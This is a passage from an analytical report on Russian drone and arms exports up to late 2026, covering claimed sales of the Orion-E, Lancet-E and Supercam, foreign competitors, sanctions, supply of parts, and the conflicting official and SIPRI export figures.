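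The Supercam claims of July 2026 all come from the maker's spokeswoman, Ekaterina Zgirovskaya, who spoke to TASS. Life.ru's *Supercam взлетел на экспорт* (2026) relays her claim of several new export contracts that year, under a headline about foreigners queuing up for the drone. Sputnik Србија's *Руски дрон Суперкам 350 после примене у Украјини освојио нова извозна тржишта* (2026) adds that Belarus's defence ministry will receive S350s under new contracts. The company also said it had sent more than 30 commercial offers in the first half of the year, though these are not sales. Sputnik's report doesn't mention Rosoboronexport. The basic S350 has both civilian and military uses, so some of the reported sales may not have gone through the state exporter.

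Rosoboronexport's part in the Indian contract is also unclear. Lenta.ru reports that Kalashnikov signed a contract with an Indian partner for Karakurts, the small reconnaissance copters that Rosoboronexport had shown in Abu Dhabi. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, reports that Kalashnikov signed it at a police and security fair in New Delhi, along with contracts for anti-drone shotguns, cartridges and pistols. The guns and ammunition are due for delivery at the end of 2026, according to the paper.

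Talks about the KUB were still going on in February 2026, when a Kalashnikov representative told TASS (2026) that the company had received many foreign requests for the KUB-2E and its reconnaissance drone.

### Orion-E

Claimed interest in the Orion-E has far exceeded visible deliveries. In July 2021 Mikheev spoke of about 15 applications for the drone. Rosoboronexport held talks with delegations from 13 countries at that month's MAKS air show, and Defense Mirror reported that deliveries could begin in 2022. By late November Mikheev cited ten contract negotiations. These figures describe different stages of a sale and probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

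At the Dubai Airshow that November, he said that Rosoboronexport had won "several export contracts" which were "now being executed". All the contracts were for the unarmed reconnaissance version, according to AIN. He did not name the buyers.

A foreign Orion first appeared in public more than four years later, when the Ethiopian Air Force displayed one at its anniversary air show at Bishoftu, south of Addis Ababa, in January 2026. Osborne (2026) reports in *Ethiopia Eyes Air Force Expansion, Modernization, New Acquisitions*, for the trade publisher Aviation Week, that the air force has taken delivery of the drone, which makes Ethiopia its first confirmed export customer. According to www1.ru, this was the first foreign delivery by the maker, Kronshtadt, and nobody had officially reported any Orion sale abroad.

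This is hard to reconcile with several contracts already under way in 2021. Some may have collapsed or been delayed, perhaps because Russia needed the drones itself after February 2022. Russia may have delivered others without anyone noticing. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) mentions reports of Orions in Algeria but does not confirm them. Ethiopia could be one of the 2021 customers, though no published source on its drone gives the contract's date.

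Accounts also differ on whether Ethiopia's Orion can carry weapons. www1.ru examined footage of the aircraft, numbered OV-1921, and found that it had no weapon mounts and that its camera unit had been moved to the front. It concluded that Ethiopia had bought a reconnaissance-only version. Abdul (2026), in *Ethiopia is operating Yak-130 trainer and Orion-E UAVs acquired from Russia*, writes that the Orion-E can carry up to 250 kg of weapons. But this is the standard figure for the armed model, and Abdul doesn't describe any mounts on the Ethiopian aircraft.

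The www1.ru account is more convincing because it relies on details of the drone itself and matches Mikheev's description of the early contracts. But it covers only one aircraft, and Ethiopia may have others. Drone Wars includes the Orion-E in its entry on Ethiopia's armed drones, but Ethiopia would be on that list anyway because of its Turkish, Chinese and Iranian aircraft.

### Lancet-E

Rosoboronexport first presented the Lancet-E abroad in Baku in 2024. A statement by Mikheev on 19 January 2026 could easily give the impression that the company had since sold it. The English versions differ:

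- Rostec: the company has signed contracts "to supply a number of UAVs".
- TASS's *Rosoboronexport to display combat-tested UAVs at UMEX 2026 expo in Abu Dhabi* (2026): contracts "for a number of these models".
- Al Defaiya: contracts "for a number of samples".

"Models" and "samples" probably both translate the Russian word *obrazets*, which in the arms trade means a type of equipment. If so, Mikheev was counting types of drone rather than individual aircraft. In the TASS version, "these models" refers to the four he had just named, the KUB-2-2E and Lancet-E loitering munitions and the Skat-350M and Supercam S350 reconnaissance drones. The statement doesn't confirm any sale of loitering munitions, because it would be true even if the contracts covered only the reconnaissance drones. Rostec's wording doesn't limit the contracts to these four types.

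A Lancet-E sale before January looks unlikely, since ZALA announced the export permits only in February. On 26 May the FSMTC said that interest was growing in some African and Middle Eastern countries and that "we expect to sign contracts this year", according to TASS's *Russia plans to sign contracts on Lancet-E munition with Africa, Mideast countries* (2026). If the agency already had such contracts, it would probably have mentioned them, though its statement doesn't rule out a buyer in another region.

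As of early December 2026, neither Russia nor any foreign government appears to have announced a signed contract for the Lancet-E. A secret contract is possible, since Ethiopia received its Orion without an official announcement. Russia's own demand may have held up exports. An earlier headline listed by www1.ru quotes the FSMTC on the Lancet-E: "Interest from other countries is high, but we ourselves need it".

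### Turkish, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli rivals

The best figures on competition cover medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, the large reusable type that includes the Orion. Drone Wars, a British group that monitors armed drones, counts 24 countries that have gained their first armed MALE drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Another eight that already had some also bought Turkish ones. Turkey therefore has 32 customers, while the Orion has one confirmed foreign operator, whose aircraft may well be unarmed.

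Turkey has sold drones to many of the governments that Rosoboronexport courts. Azerbaijan has two types of Turkish armed drone and ordered the first in June 2020, months before using it in war. Malaysia received its first Turkish Anka in April 2026, the same month that Rosoboronexport exhibited in Kuala Lumpur. Kyrgyzstan had Turkish Bayraktar TB2s by December 2021, soon after reports that it had ordered Orlans. The Orlan is a reconnaissance drone, however, so the two purchases may not have been alternatives.

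Turkish firms have also achieved more with their offers of local production. Drone Wars reports an agreement to produce Akinci drones in Saudi Arabia and a May 2026 contract for a plant in Kazakhstan, a Russian ally. Baykar, which makes the TB2, is setting up a maintenance centre in Morocco. Croatia's contract for six TB2s, including weapons, maintenance and training, was worth about $95 million. The accounts of Ethiopia's Orion cited here give no price for comparison.

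About fifteen countries have acquired Chinese armed drones, by a count of the entries in the same survey, though some no longer fly them. Customers have had problems. Jordan put its six CH-4Bs up for sale, and a US military report in 2019 suggested that Iraq had only one CH-4 in working order. Iraq still bought the larger CH-5 later, so a rival can't count on dissatisfied customers to stop buying from China.

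Iran has far fewer buyers for its large drones, but one of them is Russia. Drone Wars cites a report that Iran's deliveries to Russia included six Mohajer-6s, a type that Ethiopia has reportedly used too. Israel sells to richer customers such as Germany. It also competes on local production, and a plant to assemble Israeli drones opened in Serbia in September 2026.

The survey excludes one-way attack drones, so it can't show how the Lancet-E, the KUB or the Garpia compares with its rivals. StratPost quotes Mikheev's claim that the Garpia is the only loitering munition on the world market with a range of up to 1,000 km, but does not compare the drone with any Iranian or Israeli weapon.

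Russia's best sales prospects may be armies that already use its artillery. Unmanned Systems Group offers a military version of the Supercam, the S350M-E, to find targets for Russian Tornado and Sarma rocket launchers, which gives armies that own these launchers a practical reason to choose it. Russia could also sell to countries that want to avoid depending on one supplier, a motive Abdul sees in Ethiopia's purchase. Such a customer might buy only a few Russian drones and keep most of its fleet Turkish or Chinese.

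## How have sanctions and the war affected sales?

Russian arms exports fell steeply after 2021, according to both Rostec and foreign estimates. The Russian army's own demand for weapons probably caused most of the decline. But sanctions had made sales harder for years before the full-scale invasion, and they still slow payments and supplies.

### The sanctions since 2006

The United States first sanctioned Rosoboronexport in July 2006, under a law on weapons-related transfers to Iran. The US State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Entities* (2006) barred US agencies from buying from the company or assisting it, ended US arms sales to it and stopped new licences for sensitive exports. The measures were to last two years and did not penalise the company's foreign customers. The notice doesn't name a deal, but Daly links the sanctions to contracts for modernising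 Iran's Su-24 bombers. Rosoboronexport called them an "unfriendly act", according to RFE/RL's *Russian Arms Exporter Decries U.S. Sanctions* (2006).

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Treasury barred Americans from making loans to Rostec with terms longer than 30 days, and the European Union banned new arms trade with Russia.

The next US step, in April 2018, was much more serious for foreign buyers. In *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities*, the U.S. Treasury announced that it was blocking Rosoboronexport for supplying the Syrian government, and also blocking a bank the company owned. Blocking freezes a company's assets under US jurisdiction and generally forbids Americans to deal with it. The Treasury also warned that foreigners who knowingly helped with significant transactions for the blocked parties could be sanctioned themselves.

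Britain froze Rostec's assets on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, and the EU banned most transactions with Rostec in March. The United States blocked Rostec on 28 June. Rostec managed more than 800 entities, according to the U.S. Treasury (2022). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) explains that US blocking automatically extends to any company of which blocked parties together own at least half.

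This ownership rule would cover Kalashnikov if Rostec's stake is large enough. It wouldn't cover a drone maker outside Rostec, such as Special Technology Center, unless another blocked party owned at least half of it. The United States can also sanction a firm by name. The difference matters little to a foreign defence ministry that signs with Rosoboronexport, because Rosoboronexport is itself blocked, whoever built the drone.

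### How sanctions reach a sale

Buyers have to consider secondary sanctions, which a state threatens against foreigners who deal with a party it has sanctioned. The main US law is the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA). In 2022 the Philippines cancelled a contract for 16 Russian Mi-17 helicopters because officials feared US sanctions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Russian arms exports* (2022) suggests that US pressure may also have discouraged Indonesia and Morocco from buying Russian aircraft and air-defence systems.

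Other buyers went ahead with their purchases. Turkey received the Russian S-400 air-defence system, and the United States penalised Turkey's arms procurement agency in December 2020. India ordered the S-400 in 2018. In early 2026 it expected to receive a fourth squadron by May under the $5.43 billion deal, according to Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Russia debuts Sarma MRL as export revenue hits $15 billion*.

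None of these cases involved drones. A small order of reconnaissance drones might not count as "significant" under the US rules, which could make drones a safer purchase than fighter jets. But US officials decide what is significant, so a cautious buyer can't rely on this.

Sanctions can make it hard for buyers to pay. Dollar payments normally pass through US banks, which must freeze money meant for a blocked company, and banks elsewhere may refuse to handle the payments to protect their own access to dollars. Russian officials at the 2024 St Petersburg economic forum acknowledged payment problems and some governments' fear of sanctions, according to Starchak's *Ukraine War only Accelerating Long-Term Decline in Russian Defense Exports* (2025). Starchak reported in June 2025 that payment problems had put India's S-400 contract on hold. India was expecting more deliveries in 2026, so the problems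 seem to have delayed the contract rather than ended it.

Russia has found ways around some of these problems. It has increasingly turned to barter and undisclosed deals, according to Defense Mirror's *Counter-trade, Undisclosed Deals May be Masking Russia's Arms Export Numbers*. Naval Technology suggested that Russia's offer to build and service drones in the customer's country could also make it easier to receive payment.

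A full order book could strain a Russian manufacturer's finances until its customers pay. Export customers usually pay little in advance, so firms have to borrow to build the weapons, and Cranny-Evans put interest rates at 17%. Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, warned in 2024 that expensive credit could bankrupt many enterprises.

Sanctions have also limited Russia's access to the fairs where sales begin. In March 2022 the British government banned Russian delegations from the Farnborough air show. Defence24's *Behind Putin's $15 billion arms revenue claim* (2026) reports that Russia has missed two Singapore Airshows in a row, though it doesn't establish whether sanctions were the reason. Rosoboronexport probably loses few drone sales from these absences, because the governments it courts can see its products in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur.

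### Foreign parts

Russian manufacturers were losing foreign suppliers before the 2022 sanctions. Facon (2026) points out in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions between resilience and degradation* that the annexation of Crimea ended most of their cooperation with Ukraine's defence industry. Starchak writes that later sanctions delayed major projects and forced manufacturers to use poorer components, which led to malfunctions.

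The Garpiya-A1, the Russian army's counterpart of the exported Garpia-A1E, depends on a Chinese engine, the L550E. Reuters obtained internal documents from the drone's maker, Kupol, a sanctioned plant in Izhevsk. According to Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* (2025), the documents show that a steady supply of these engines let Kupol plan for more than 6,000 drones in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. European officials believe the engines reached Russia by indirect routes. China denies direct involvement in supplying lethal aid.

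In December 2022 Reuters, the Russian outlet iStories and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported on Western electronics in the Orlan-10 drone and traced some of the trading firms that had supplied its maker.

Sanctions have not stopped Russia from building either drone in quantity, but they have made supply riskier for foreign customers. A buyer of the Garpia-A1E would probably need replacement engines from China, and a factory abroad would probably need Chinese engines too. If China tightened its controls or an intermediary closed, Russia could keep the remaining engines for its own army.

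### The Russian army comes first

Mikheev acknowledges this order of priority but says Almaz-Antey can now export the Garpia-A1E "without compromising the country's defence capability", as TechRadar's *Russia is now shopping a 1,000-kilometre kamikaze drone abroad* quoted him in August 2026.

There were probably few drones to spare for export in 2025. Kupol planned to make an average of about 500 drones a month that year, and Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters that Russia was launching about the same number. Kupol had also contracted to deliver more than 6,000 to the defence ministry, nearly all of its planned output. Ukraine struck the plant on 1 July 2025 and temporarily halted the production line. Mikheev's claim could still be true a year later if output has kept growing, but he gave no production figure to support it.

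Cranny-Evans reports that Myanmar ordered Orlan-10 drones in 2021 and commissioned them in late 2025. The Russian army's heavy use of the Orlan in Ukraine is a plausible reason for the gap, but some of the drones may have arrived well before the commissioning ceremony.

The fall in exports extends well beyond drones. In November 2025 Chemezov told reporters in Dubai that defence exports had halved since 2022 because "we have had to supply most of our production to our army" (Maccioni and Stolyarov, 2025, *Rostec says defence exports halved since 2022 as Russian orders dominated*). He said that sanctions had complicated Rostec's work but had not affected overall output. His admission that exports halved is more credible than his claim about sanctions, which he has an obvious reason to play down.

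Rostec would like to export more because the Russian state pays badly. According to Cranny-Evans, Chemezov told Putin in 2023 that Rostec's net profit had fallen from 163 billion roubles to 39 billion, mainly because it had taken on more state orders with little or no profit.

### What the totals measure

Officials quote several large figures for Russian arms exports, but the figures measure different things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) provides the main independent data.

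| Figure | Period or date | Source | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $15 billion | 2025 | Putin, Mikheev | Foreign currency earned |
| More than $13 billion | First half of 2026 | Mikheev | Contracts signed |
| More than $65 billion | October 2026 | Mikheev | Order book |
| 6.8% of world exports, down from 21% | 2021–25, against 2016–20 | SIPRI | Volume of major arms delivered |

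Putin announced the $15 billion in "foreign exchange earnings" on 30 January 2026 and said that the goods had gone to more than 30 countries, according to Reuters' *Putin praises Russian military exports despite Western pressure* (2026). Defence24 notes that he did not define the term. The total could be gross or net, and it could cover goods delivered or only contracted. In April, according to TASS, Mikheev said that Rosoboronexport's own revenue was also $15 billion. Both statements could be true, but if Rosoboronexport handles only a little over 85% of exports, Russia's total should be noticeably higher than the company's.

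The $13 billion covers contracts signed in the first half of 2026, although RIA Novosti presented it in September as the figure for the year so far. Mikheev said it matched the total for all of 2025. According to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, he also said that Russia had delivered arms to 20 "friendly" countries in those six months and had fulfilled over half of its export plan for the year.

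The order book is the value of signed contracts that Russia has not yet fulfilled. Mikheev said in October that it covered more than 800 contracts, according to the newspaper Kommersant. Pavel Luzin, a Russian defence analyst, told Starchak that the total also includes options and memorandums of intent, which would make it less firm than a total of signed contracts alone. The order book also grows when Russia delivers late, so growth isn't necessarily a good sign.

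The $15 billion can be roughly checked against Rosoboronexport's own figures. Its order book stood at about $55 billion at the end of 2024, and adding roughly $13 billion of contracts from 2025 would bring it to $68 billion. In January 2026 Mikheev put it at just over $60 billion, which suggests Russia fulfilled or lost only about $8 billion of orders during 2025. The figures are rounded, and late payments for old deliveries or advances on new ones could explain the gap between this estimate and the $15 billion. But $8 billion is much closer to Chemezov's account of halved exports than to Putin's account of a return to pre-war earnings.

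SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that the volume of Russia's major arms exports fell by 64% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. SIPRI measures volume with an index of the weapons' military value, which does not depend on the price paid. Russia was the only one of the ten largest suppliers whose exports fell. India received 48% of Russia's exports in 2021–25, and China and Belarus received 13% each.

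In those five years SIPRI identified 30 states that received major arms from Russia, while Putin claimed more than 30 customers in 2025 alone. He was counting all military goods, which would include ammunition and spare parts, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

### Where the $3 billion figure comes from

Many articles state that Russian arms exports fell from $14.6 billion in 2021 to about $3 billion in 2023. In September 2026, Daly attributed these figures to SIPRI, citing a SIPRI publication and Defense News. But Defense News had credited the Jamestown Foundation, which publishes Daly's work. His earlier Jamestown article, *Russian Arms Exports Collapse by 92 Percent as Military-Industrial Complex Fails* (2025), took the figures from a piece by the outlet Arbat Media dated 30 November 2024.

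The earliest identifiable source is a talk Luzin gave at a conference in Berlin in late November 2024. *Russia's arms exports slump, Kremlin preparing for possible war with Nato* (Aris, 2024) reports that he gave figures of $14.6 billion for 2021, $8 billion for 2022 and $3 billion for 2023, and expected less than $1 billion for 2024. The 2021 figure is official. Dmitry Shugayev, the head of the FSMTC, announced it in August 2022 as the value of weapons delivered the year before, according to *It became known how much Russia profited from arms sales in 2021* (2022). Aris doesn't explain how Luzin arrived at the later figures.

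Chemezov gave a competing series the same month, which www1.ru (2024) reported.

| Year | Luzin | Chemezov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $14.6 billion | About $15 billion |
| 2022 | $8 billion | About $7 billion |
| 2023 | $3 billion | About $6 billion |
| 2024 (forecast) | Under $1 billion | Less than in 2023 |

Chemezov and Luzin agree that exports roughly halved in 2022 but disagree about how far they fell afterwards. Chemezov had access to the accounts and little reason to exaggerate the decline, so his figures are safer to use until Luzin's method is known.

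Defense News gives a much higher figure for 2024, $13.75 billion, and describes it as a Russian government claim. The figure matches an estimate that Igor Korotchenko, who runs a Moscow centre on the arms trade, gave Defense Mirror in March 2024. He divided a $55 billion order book by four, assuming that an average contract takes four years. This method gives a fair estimate of annual exports only if Russia delivers on schedule, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has acknowledged that it sometimes doesn't, according to Starchak.

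### Why exports fell

Russia's arms export volume fell by 47% in two years from 2022. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's arms exports plunge by 47% since full-scale invasion's start, SIPRI reports*, SIPRI's March 2025 report named three likely causes: the priority Russia gave to its own forces, trade sanctions, and pressure from the United States and its allies on buyers.

The Russian army's own demand best explains the timing of the fall in exports. Exports roughly halved in the first year of the full-scale war, while Russia's arms industry kept growing. The combined arms revenues of Rostec and United Shipbuilding Corporation rose by 23% to $31.2 billion despite a shortage of components, according to SIPRI figures in bne IntelliNews' *Russian arms revenues rise 23% as domestic war demand offsets export collapse*. If sanctions had been the main constraint on production, total output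 should have fallen too. Russia could still have lost customers because of sanctions without reducing output.

Russian arms exports had fallen before the full-scale war began in 2022. UNITED24 Media, citing SIPRI data, reports that export volumes in 2020 and 2021 were between 22% and 73% lower than in any year from 2000 to 2019. India began reducing its Russian arms imports in 2014, three years before CAATSA, because it wanted more suppliers and a stronger arms industry of its own. CSIS's *Seller's Remorse* dates Russia's declining competitiveness to the early 2010s and attributes it to earlier Western sanctions and the growth of Chinese and Indian production.

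The official dollar figures show no such early decline. Shugayev said deliveries had stayed at $14–15 billion a year for a decade. Higher prices, or more sales of services, spare parts and other goods outside SIPRI's index, could explain part of the difference.

Lost Chinese orders contributed more to the latest fall in sales than lost Indian ones. George and colleagues attribute the drop between the two five-year periods largely to Algeria, China and Egypt. China's total arms imports fell by 72%, while India's fell by only 4%. Algeria's imports had peaked in 2016–20, so some decline there was likely anyway. But India has turned down Russian fighters, tanks and helicopters in recent years, according to Starchak, which could reduce future deliveries.

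Korotchenko disputes that the physical volume of exports fell. He argues that US sanctions instead forced Russia to stop disclosing customers and deliveries, so SIPRI now misses them. His point about secrecy has some support, since George and colleagues warn that their estimate for Algeria may be too low. But secrecy can't explain why the head of Rostec, who doesn't depend on SIPRI for his information, also reported that exports had halved.

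### Have exports recovered?

Russia's much higher weapons output is the best argument for a recovery. bne IntelliNews' *Russia claims arms exports rebound to $15bn in 2025* (2026) argues that output grew enough in 2025 to leave a surplus for export, and cites the Kiel Institute's finding that production had doubled or tripled in most categories since late 2022. Some large orders have moved forward. Algeria received its first two Su-57E fighters in November 2025, according to Cranny-Evans, and Daly cites a report that a first batch of 20 Su-35s for Iran was complete by July 2026.

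SIPRI's five-year comparison combines 2025 with four other years, so it can't rule out a rebound in 2025. At the end of that year, SIPRI counted at least 68 Russian combat aircraft on order or selected for purchase by foreign customers, compared with at least 180 French and 936 American ones. The low Russian figure is hard to reconcile with Rosoboronexport's claim of a record order book, though secret contracts and goods outside SIPRI's categories could explain some of the difference.

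In November 2025, Chemezov said that Russia would return to second place among arms exporters "in about two or three years", according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ten weeks later, Putin announced that export earnings were at the pre-war level. Chemezov may have been speaking only of Rostec, while Putin's total covered all exporters. But Rostec makes up so much of the industry that this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their statements. Exports have probably recovered partially since 2023, but a full return to the pre-war level remains unproven.

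None of these sources gives a separate total for drones. Novichkov (2021) reported that the $1.3 billion of contracts Rostec announced at the 2021 Dubai Airshow covered combat aircraft, helicopters, drones and engines together. Kommersant's account of the October 2026 order book lists engines, naval equipment, communications, avionics and space systems among the goods in high demand, but not drones. Drones are also cheap compared with fighters and air-defence systems, so their sales could double or collapse without visibly changing a total of $15 billion.
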